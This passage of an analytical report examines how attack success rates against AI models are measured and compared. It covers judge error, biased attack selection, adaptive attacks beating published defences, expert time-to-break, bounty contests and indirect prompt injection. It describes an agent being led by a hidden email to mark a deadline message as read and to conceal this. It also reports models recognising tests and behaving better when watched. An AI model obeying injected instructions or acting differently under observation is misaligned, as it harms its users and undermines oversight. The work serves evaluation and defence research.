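A test's requests can also be poorly chosen. If many of them are mild or borderline, a high success rate is weak evidence of danger. The study of 17 jailbreaks used 160 requests that were supposed to violate developers' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, the models complied with 31% to 52% of them at the first try, which suggests that the models were unsafe or the requests were mild. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless.

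The same problem affects comparisons between topics. If attacks on a model succeed more often for hate speech than for crime, the reason may be that the hate-speech requests were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues found no principled way in current practice to match the difficulty of requests across topics.

Testers also disagree about which answers count as successes. *JailMeter* requires a complete answer to the harmful request, while *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also counts partial ones. The crudest method searches for stock phrases of refusal and counts any response without one as a success. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks that translated requests into less common languages had a 96.0% success rate by this method, but only 2.7% when an AI judge also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one model, 31 of the 50 selected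 responses only translated the request back into English.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to a Llama 2 model. In the single-try test, every response had contained a refusal phrase. After 100 tries per request, the phrase search found at least one success for 100% of the requests, a trained classifier for 80% and the AI judge for 50%. The researchers' informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Repeating the requests did break the model on many of them, but the phrase search gave a success rate more than twice as high as the researchers' reading did.

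Searching responses for refusals can also miss successful attacks. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) read a sample of responses that five AI judges had unanimously rated harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and most of those then supplied what the request asked for. A judge that reads only the opening would count these responses as safe.

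### Is the new model safer than the last?

The claim developers make most often about resistance is that a new model is more resistant than the old one. Choosing the test attacks unfairly can make this look true when it isn't. Suppose two models are equally resistant. Each fails against 100 of the same 1,000 attacks, and the two sets of 100 overlap little more than they would by chance. If the developer tests the new model on only the 100 attacks that broke the old one, the new model will fail against about ten. It will look ten times as resistant as the old model, although the developer has made no progress.

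OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra have this bias. OpenAI had attacker models generate the prompts specifically to beat older models, so lower scores for those models are expected, as OpenAI acknowledges in the system card. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. This helps to show that Astra learned to resist more than the particular attacks in its training, but the bias remains because that attacker also targeted older models. If the refusal rates that OpenAI announced for cyber jailbreaks came from prompts generated in this way, they probably exaggerate the improvement.

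Two other results are better evidence that Astra improved. Astra did better than earlier models in an OpenAI test in which attackers responded to each model's answers over several turns, so no model faced only attacks designed for another. Gray Swan tested resistance to prompt injection using 1,810 attacks from contests held months before Astra's release. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results make it likely that Astra is harder to attack than its predecessor, though not by the nearly fivefold margin that the refusal rates imply.

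The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, on a Gray Swan test used by Anthropic, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra also comes from a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, but a reader would need to know that the attacks, scenarios and safeguards were the same before concluding that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

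Figures from a developer's older documents are a poor baseline, because the test may have changed since. OpenAI warns that its policies, judges and datasets evolve, and that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new attacks. Someone who compared Sonnet 5's score with the one in Sonnet 4.6's original card could conclude that the new model is weaker when the test is just harder. Running the old model on the new test gives a score that can be compared.

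Attack success rates also can't be compared when a company publishes only how much its rate improved. According to VentureBeat, Google's model card for Gemini 3 reported safety gains over earlier models without giving absolute attack success rates. A company that says it halved the rate may have cut it from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, and the difference would matter to a customer.

Franco's study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is an unusually careful outside comparison of successive models. It tested three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests, using both an adaptive search by software and a single attempt at persuasion. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

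| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

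The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst overall. Fable 5 did best, but much of its advantage against adaptive search came from giving no response. Among attempts that got an answer, Fable 5 failed almost as often as Opus 4.8. Franco therefore distinguishes between refusing more often and being harder to break. The rates for all attempts are still the better measure of misuse risk, because an attacker who gets no response gets no help. The rates for answered attempts help explain why the models differ, but they don't compare the models on equal terms either, because each model answered a different set of prompts.

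Franco also checked whether the order of the models depended on how many votes were needed to count an attack as successful. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate whether one vote was enough or all five were needed. Opus 4.8 had the highest rate when one or two votes were enough, but Fable 5.1 had the highest when three or more were needed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges can agree almost completely and still be wrong, so even unanimous votes may be incorrect.

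Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months after Fable 5 and with a different attacker model, which is the comparison's biggest weakness. If the newer attacker was stronger, it would make Fable 5.1 look worse than it is. Franco replies that Fable 5.1 resisted adaptive search better than Fable 5 on child-safety requests, which a stronger attacker alone can't explain. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show how much of the overall gap comes from the attacker. Franco hasn't attacked Fable 5 again with the newer attacker, which would help settle the question.

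Anthropic's tests give Franco's finding some support. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In longer conversations it did about as well as its predecessor. The first result is fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent an unfavourable finding about its own product. But the tests covered a wider range of behaviour than jailbreaks, so they can't confirm the size of the decline Franco measured.

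### What a sound comparison needs

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, choose estimands worth comparing, check that the requests are really harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack. Nguyen and colleagues add practical details, such as recording the limit on responses and the rule for stopping. For a comparison between two systems, their advice and the problems with successive models suggest these conditions:

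- The testers use the same harmful requests and do not select them for having beaten one of the systems.
- Both systems face the same attacks, or the same attacker with the same budget for adapting to each.
- Each request gets the same number of tries, and the testers combine the results in the same way.
- The testers use comparable versions and settings, and state which safeguards were on.
- The criterion for success is the same, and the testers have checked the judge against human labels on answers from both systems.

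Using the same procedure doesn't always make two attack success rates comparable. If a developer has trained its new model on the test questions, rerunning the old test will show a misleading improvement. Sometimes the procedure should differ. For example, a tester comparing how a system handles toxic speech in English and French needs the same definition of toxic speech for both languages but different prompts.

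A large gap can be informative even when the judge is imperfect. If two systems have the same true success rate on single tries, judge error can't make their measured rates differ by more than the difference in how often the judge catches successful attacks on each system, or the difference in how often it wrongly flags failed ones, whichever is larger. In the example of systems A and B, both differences were 14 percentage points, and so was the false gap. The 2025 comparison of ten commercial models on weapons-related requests found success rates from 2% to 96%. To produce that gap between equally resistant systems, the judge would have to catch nearly all successful attacks on one system and almost none on the other, or wrongly flag nearly all failed attacks on one and almost none on the other. Plausible judge error therefore can't overturn the conclusion that those two models differ. But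 a difference of one percentage point in false alarms could erase the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 2.3% on Gray Swan's chemical-weapons test.

Even a large gap between two success rates can come from an unequal number of tries, since an attack that succeeds 1% of the time with one try can succeed 98% of the time with 392. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 was far easier to break than Claude Fable 5, and its comparison avoids this problem because it used the same requests, attacks and limits for both models.

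## How much does the result depend on the attacker's skill and effort?

Testing two systems with the same attacks makes the comparison fair, but the attacks may still be weak. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defences whose creators had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

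### Why a defence can stop every known attack and still fail

People who build a defence often test it only against attacks that others have published. Suppose the bookshop's programmers notice that every successful trick so far ended with the bot typing the murderer's name. They add a filter that blocks any reply containing the name, and it stops all the old tricks. But a customer who works out what the filter does can get the bot to describe the murderer instead. The filter's success against the old tricks showed only that they all produced the name.

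Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested four kinds of defence with automated attacks:

| Kind of defence | Defences retested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% against each |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
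| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% against three, 71% against PIGuard |
| Hidden checks that rely on the attacker's ignorance | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case against Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% against MELON |

Some of these defences had looked excellent when tested with fixed attacks. A standard set of such attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2% against their defence.

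The MELON result gives an idea of how much knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. The attacking software succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% with the full details, so secrecy gave MELON only a little protection. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know how a defence works, which makes the 95% figure the fairer measure.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest in which more than 500 participants found successful attacks in every scenario. In a smaller set of scenarios used to compare people with software, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants collectively succeeded every time. The contestants' figure pools the efforts of many people, so it doesn't show that one skilled person is better than the software.

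These percentages are limited evidence about commercial chatbots. Only the tests of RPO and Circuit Breakers clearly concerned jailbreaks, while the others mostly concerned prompt injection. The researchers also attacked each defence separately, whereas a company can combine several and ban people who keep trying. Some of the attacks used a filter's confidence scores, which an ordinary user wouldn't see.

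Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defence isn't robust if even one adaptive attack of the kinds they describe defeats it. That is a reasonable standard for inventors who claim near-perfect protection, but it doesn't help a customer choose between products that all fail it.

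### Every system broke, but some took much longer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards they had tested. These attacks reliably produced forbidden answers that were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack, an increase in time that AISI puts at roughly 40-fold.

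The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an improvement "between model generations". That wording suggests successive models from one company, but AISI doesn't name the systems or say that they had the same developer. If they didn't, some of the gap may reflect how much each company invested in safeguards rather than progress over six months.

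The ten minutes also don't include the work of discovering the public attack. Someone attacking the later system had to discover an attack themselves, which accounts for part of the difference. This doesn't make the measurement wrong, since a product that still fails against a public attack is easier to misuse. But if someone published a working attack on the later system, other people might also need only minutes to break it, until its developer fixed the weakness.

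Luck could also explain some of the gap. Suppose an attacker who hasn't yet found a jailbreak is equally likely to find one in each minute of work. The times needed to jailbreak two equally resistant systems would then differ by a factor of at least 42 in about 5% of comparisons. Expert work is probably less random than that, and AISI has found other large gaps, so the difference is very likely real. The true ratio could still be well above or below 40.

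### Investment mattered more than capability

AISI's 40-fold figure applies to biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI described a model that took his team about five hours to break for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. So even if a model is hard to jailbreak on the subject its developer tested, it may be much easier to jailbreak on another. Davies also found that some companies' recent models took about 30 minutes to break, while others' took about five hours.

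More capable models tended to be only slightly better at resisting attacks from a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan. AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance.

AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much a company puts into developing and testing its defences. The weak correlation supports this only indirectly, because most of the variation could have other causes, and Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability. The differences between subjects are better evidence, because the same model is equally intelligent whether a user asks about biology or something else. A gap between five hours and ten minutes must therefore come mainly from the safeguards or the requests.

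OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) fits this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's most capable released model at the time, but without its surrounding safeguards it resisted jailbreaks about as well as recent predecessors. OpenAI reports that the complete cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. It warns that this increase included more disruption to legitimate users, so not all of it reflects better detection of attackers.

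### What 2026 adds

AISI had listed no second trends report by late October 2026, so there is no newer figure to extend the comparison from ten minutes to seven hours. The six hours AISI needed to break GPT-5.5 can't extend it, because that jailbreak was for cyber requests. It is weak evidence that strong protection had spread beyond biology. In 2025, Davies's team needed only about ten minutes to jailbreak one model for requests outside biology, but the models and the requests were different.

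AISI's experts also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks worked during long tasks, where an AI agent has to take many steps, and didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them before release, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. FAR.AI's fixed attacks failed against GPT-5.6, as they did against GPT-5.5, though again the safeguards may have changed between AISI's test and FAR.AI's.

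### Anthropic's bounty and its public challenge

Anthropic tested its safety classifiers with two large groups of attackers, first in a private bounty programme and then in a week-long public challenge in February 2025. Sharma and colleagues found no universal jailbreak among the bounty reports, but one team in the public challenge found a universal jailbreak.

| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
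|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 405 invited from 800 applicants, about 183 active | 339 participants |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions about chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader available during the attack |
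| Result | No universal jailbreak in 113 reports | Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Payments | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The two systems were probably quite different. The bounty prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. By the time of the public challenge, Anthropic had built classifiers for chemical-weapons content that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. It opened the challenge as a demonstration of its new technique, so participants probably attacked something close to this version. A system that lets more harmless requests through is likely to let more attacks through.

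Participants in the public challenge also had advantages that criminals would lack. Anthropic points out that they quickly learned from its grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Nobody passed all eight levels until the sixth day, by which time a real product might have had different defences.

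The payment rules affected what participants attempted. In the bounty, an answer counted towards payment once it contained half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. Participants had little reason to improve on that, and Sharma and colleagues accept that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Many of the highest-scoring reports relied instead on weaknesses in the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to match many points on the marking scheme. When the researchers required as much detail as in an unguarded model's answer, no report answered more than five of the ten questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

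The difference between finding no universal jailbreaks and finding one is only weak evidence that one defence was stronger. If attackers found them at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would be a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The two results are therefore compatible with equally strong defences, even before allowing for the different rules. The bounty prototype was probably harder to break, but the best evidence for this is that it refused nearly half of all requests.

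Later attackers needed far less money than either programme had paid out. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, describes an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 in queries and for OpenAI's GPT-5 input filter for about $210. The attack took months to develop and used accounts exempt from bans, so those prices would matter most to an attacker who already had the software and could avoid being banned.

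### What an hour of testing is worth

Adding up the hours spent on testing counts a newcomer's hour the same as an hour from someone who breaks safeguards professionally. Hundreds of people spent about 3,700 hours on Anthropic's challenge and found one universal jailbreak, while AISI's experts found one for another well-defended system in just over seven hours. The systems differed, so nobody can work out from these figures how many hours of public testing equal one hour of AISI's time.

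Skill can make a large difference even when everyone uses the same tools. FAR.AI found that the combinations an expert chose from its toolkit were far more successful than those chosen at random. The time each person spends also matters. Active bounty participants averaged about 26 hours each, and participants in the public challenge averaged 11. People who each stop after 11 hours may never find an attack that takes one person 20 hours to develop, however many of them take part.

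Pay may also limit how hard people try. Total payments came to about $20 per estimated hour in the bounty and $15 in the public challenge, where only four entries won anything. Many participants presumably enjoyed the problem or wanted the recognition, so they may have tried hard despite the low pay. But with pay this low, these programmes can't show what a well-funded group would achieve if it expected a much larger reward.

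Computing time is even harder to interpret. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran automatic searches for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. The number is good evidence that OpenAI made a serious effort to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how efficient the search was or how many weaknesses remained, because a poor method could use as much computing time as a good one.

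A developer that reports hours of testing should say who did the work, what they knew about the defences, whether they could be banned, what feedback they received and what they stood to gain. It should report the time to the first success as well as the total. A total of 1,000 hours is reassuring if nobody succeeded until hour 900, but much less so if somebody succeeded in the first hour and the others carried on.

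### Using effort to compare systems

AISI's experts are now much like Kaur's hypothetical team that breaks nearly everything. So knowing whether they broke a system is nearly useless for comparing it with the others they test, although it would be remarkable if they failed to break one.

The time experts need to break each system can still distinguish the systems. In AISI's biology comparison, they needed ten minutes for the earlier system and seven hours for the later one. If AISI had stopped after one hour on each, it would have reported that the earlier system was vulnerable and that the later one had resisted. After a full working week on each, it would have reported that both were vulnerable. The verdict on the later system would have changed with the time limit, even though its safeguards were the same. Reporting the time needed avoids this problem. When testers run out of time without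 succeeding, they can report the time they spent as a minimum.

Money can serve the same purpose if testers count the same costs. FAR.AI's estimates included queries but not labour, and AISI's expert hours counted only labour, so neither figure can replace the other. A system might be cheap to attack for someone who already has specialised software but very expensive for someone who has to develop it.

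Making attacks harder protects the public only if it stops or delays real attackers. Seven hours of work would hardly discourage a determined group of experts. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own staff to develop a similar attack, which is plausible, but its comparison didn't measure this. OpenAI argues that difficulty also matters because serious cyber misuse takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would face rapidly increasing effort and worse results. A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle, so the effort needed to find one is more informative than the effort needed to get a single bad answer.

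Davies himself calls time to break a "pretty rough metric". It depends on what attackers know as well as on the system, and his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defences have improved. If attackers had better tools in 2026 than in 2025, a system that took seven hours to break in 2026 would be more resistant than one that took seven hours in 2025.

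## Does a test result still hold for the product people use?

FAR.AI attacked Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had retrained the classifier that guards the model against biological misuse, so FAR.AI's biology result applies to the earlier version. Testers rarely attack exactly what the public uses, and developers keep changing their products. Some of these differences hardly affect a test result, but others can turn a perfect score into almost complete failure.

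### The model, the product and the interface

In a single round of testing by SecureBio, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, while the variants with full safeguards refused all of them.

The product's score matters more to most people, but the model's score is still relevant. SecureBio points out that an attacker might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, or a developer might switch them off for trusted users. In either case, the model's own refusals are an important remaining defence. One product name can therefore cover several configurations that differ greatly in resistance to attack.

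The same caution applies to AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending emails or running code. VentureBeat reported a hijacking rate of 31% for an Anthropic browser agent before its safeguards engaged. A customer who runs the agent with those safeguards on can't use that figure to estimate the risk.

Interfaces differ too. Developers reach a model through an API, which gives them controls that a consumer app hides. When FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, it used DeepSeek's official API and tried three attacks. According to *Security Stress Test*, they needed different kinds of access:

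| What the attacker had to control | Time needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| The user's message and the developer's standing instructions | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Both of these and the opening of the model's reply | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Someone typing into a chat window controls only the user's message, so they normally couldn't use two of the three attacks. The 15-minute attack might work in a consumer app, but the app could have filters that the API lacks. The API result matters more for serious misuse, because a determined attacker can sign up for API access.

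DeepSeek-V4-Pro also blocked every harmful request that FAR.AI sent without a jailbreak, so a test that used only such requests would have given it a perfect score.

### Products that change after the test

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months. The system passed blocked questions to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it on new data. In the company's tests, the number of biology questions diverted to Opus 5 fell by about 85%.

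Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, as well as research questions that could serve either medicine or weapons. But the announcement gives no success rate for jailbreaks against it. A filter that lets more through may make it easier for attackers to disguise a request, while better training may help it recognise disguises. Outsiders can't tell which effect was larger without another test. That test should also cover Opus 5, because it answers the questions the classifier blocks. In a separate change, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5's safeguards after the model's suspension in June 2026.

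A product can change without getting a new name. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, a safety document with new sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection, which covers updated versions of two existing models. A claim that "GPT-6 Sol resisted our attacks" is therefore ambiguous unless the testers give a date.

A newer model can be less resistant than its predecessor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's disclosure that jailbreak resistance had worsened in both GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse, and Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated. Tests from before that adjustment might understate the released models' resistance, while tests of the previous generation might overstate it.

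A weakness sometimes carries over to a new model. FAR.AI's 15-minute attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro used an unmodified jailbreak that somebody had written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. In this case the result for the old model still held for the new one, and DeepSeek could have found the problem before release by trying an attack that was already public.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so DeepSeek can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The jailbreak should keep working on those copies unless whoever runs them adds filters. But the May test doesn't cover later versions, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which the hosting company Fireworks AI offers, according to its *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics*.

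Evidence from failed attacks goes out of date sooner, because last year's tests couldn't have included methods that attackers have learned since. Descriptions of red-team programmes also go out of date. Anthropic's September 2025 description of its work with government institutes is still useful for judging how the company treats outside testers, but it is poor evidence about a classifier that Anthropic retrained in August 2026.

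### Other languages and media

The language and medium of a request also affect the result, as *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* found with seven models. On standard text benchmarks, GPT-5.2 had the highest average rate of safe answers (91.59%), followed by Gemini 3 Pro (88.06%), according to the study's summary page, *A Safety Report*. The researchers tested deliberate attacks, other languages and images separately, so neither average measures the whole product's resistance to attack.

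### Agents that read what strangers write

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. An agent also faces attackers who never talk to it, because it reads emails, web pages and files that other people wrote. An attacker can hide instructions in that material and get the agent to act against its user. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan ran it with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Each of the 41 scenarios had an innocent task, a place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action to trigger. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox and wants the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as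 read, so the user misses it.

Contestants had to get the agent to perform the harmful action and hide it in its final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and an AI judge scored the reply. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, which is a possible conflict of interest, but contestants didn't know which company's model they were attacking.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low success rate against Opus 4.5, contestants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

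Dziemian and colleagues go too far in describing the contest's rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, because the rates average over beginners and failed drafts. Their reason is that contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers usually wouldn't. In another Gray Swan test, which used very strong attacks, Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The tests differ in other ways too, but a skilled attacker could clearly do much better than the contest average.

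Results from chat are a poor guide to how often agents will fail. In an earlier Gray Swan contest, in March and April 2025, contestants attacked the same 22 models both directly through chat and through hidden instructions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for hidden instructions. When the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Contestants chose their own attacks, so the exact ratio isn't reliable, but the chat figures alone would have greatly understated the risk.

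Chat tests are somewhat better at predicting which companies' models are more resistant. Anthropic's models did well in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests and in both agent contests, while Google's did worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's in FAR.AI's tests and in the 2026 contest. Grok is an exception. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on every model, Grok 4 was more resistant than all but the Claude family, but its successor, Grok 4.5, was the easiest of four models for FAR.AI to jailbreak. Because these are different versions, the results don't prove that one model can rank high on one test and low on the other.

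It would not be surprising, though, because the two tests check different defences. A classifier built to detect content about biological weapons would not flag an agent marking an email as read. Training an agent to ignore instructions in web pages won't necessarily make it refuse a dangerous request from its own user.

Test results for one kind of agent can also be a poor guide to how another kind will perform. Across the 2026 contest, attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents calling software tools, 3.13% against agents operating a screen and 2.51% against coding agents. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable when operating a screen (16.2%) than when calling tools (8.9%). For someone choosing an agent to browse the web, a test of browsing is therefore more useful than a test of another task.

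### When an attack carries over to another model

Testers sometimes have to attack a stand-in. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI tested whether harmful fine-tuning (further training on bad examples) could remove safeguards. It used a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 in place of the full 671-billion-parameter model, though it included the full R1 in its jailbreak tests. Whether a stand-in's result applies to the real target depends on how well attacks transfer, meaning how often an attack found on one model also works on another.

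Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between models by running 2,679 successful attacks from their contest on all 13 models and two more. Attacks that had beaten strong models often worked on others. Of the 44 in the sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models, though with so few attacks, those percentages could be off by about 15 points. Attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models.

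Some attacks transfer because many models share a weakness. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. But contestants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next, so the transfer rates may be higher than for attacks developed separately.

An attack that beats a stand-in which is harder to break than the product will probably beat the product too, but success against an easier stand-in is weak evidence. A failed attack is reassuring if the stand-in is the easier target, but not if it is the harder one. The tester therefore has to know which of the two is more resistant, and that may be what the test was supposed to find out.

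A closely related model is a better stand-in for the product than an unrelated one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, which fits the DeepSeek case. But related models can still differ a lot. The collected attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that drop is probably a selection effect, since some of the attacks were chosen because they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none were chosen for beating Gemini 3 Pro.

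The same model can behave differently when its settings change. Dziemian and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in most models, to be fair to those that lacked it. In the one comparison they made, the collected attacks succeeded 35% of the time on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it. That gap is small, but people who turn on reasoning in the other models are using a configuration that contestants didn't attack.

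### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and sometimes told the researchers so. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

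There is experimental evidence that a model can behave better when it recognises a test. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some cases when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal features linked to recognising a test, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. It was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its improvement. OpenAI also accepts that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which examine whether a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

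Evaluation awareness appears to be growing. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra in the newer model's system card, published in November 2026. The testing organisation Apollo Research had already found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. In GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

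Those warnings mainly concern what a model does on its own initiative, such as deceiving its user. A model's awareness that it is being tested usually matters less for resistance to outside attackers. A red-teamer and a criminal can send the same words through the same interface, so the model has little basis for treating them differently. Separate safety classifiers and account bans don't depend on whether the main model detects a test. If a tester gets a harmful answer, the weakness is real either way.

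A model's ability to recognise a test matters more when attacks fail and the test looks artificial, as a list of stock prompts or an inbox of invented emails might. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed when the model doesn't recognise a test, and none succeed when it does. If it recognises a test in 41% of samples, the measured success rate will be 5.9%. The test could therefore miss about two-fifths of the successful attacks, but it couldn't make a very weak model appear unbreakable. This assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every attack as a test and that testers can tell when it does. Mowshowitz doubts the second assumption, because GPT-6 Astra could recognise a test without mentioning it.

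A test could also understate a model's resistance. The model might comply with a dangerous request that looks like an exercise, because real harm seems unlikely, but refuse the same request if it seemed genuine.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. Anthropic rewrote artificial scenarios to make them more plausible and found that models showed less evaluation awareness. Testers could give agents inboxes and websites that resemble real ones. They could also replay jailbreaks that developers have caught in ordinary use and check whether the model refuses them as often as it did when real users sent them.

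## Does having a red-team programme predict resistance to attack?

Red-team programmes work as evidence much like the burglars in the bank-vault example. Suppose, for illustration, that half of AI systems resist attack, and that 95% of the resistant systems and 90% of the weak ones come from developers with a programme. Learning that a developer has a programme then raises the probability that its system is resistant from 50% to only 51%. Learning that the developer has none lowers it to 33%, because 10% of weak systems but only 5% of resistant ones come from developers without a programme.

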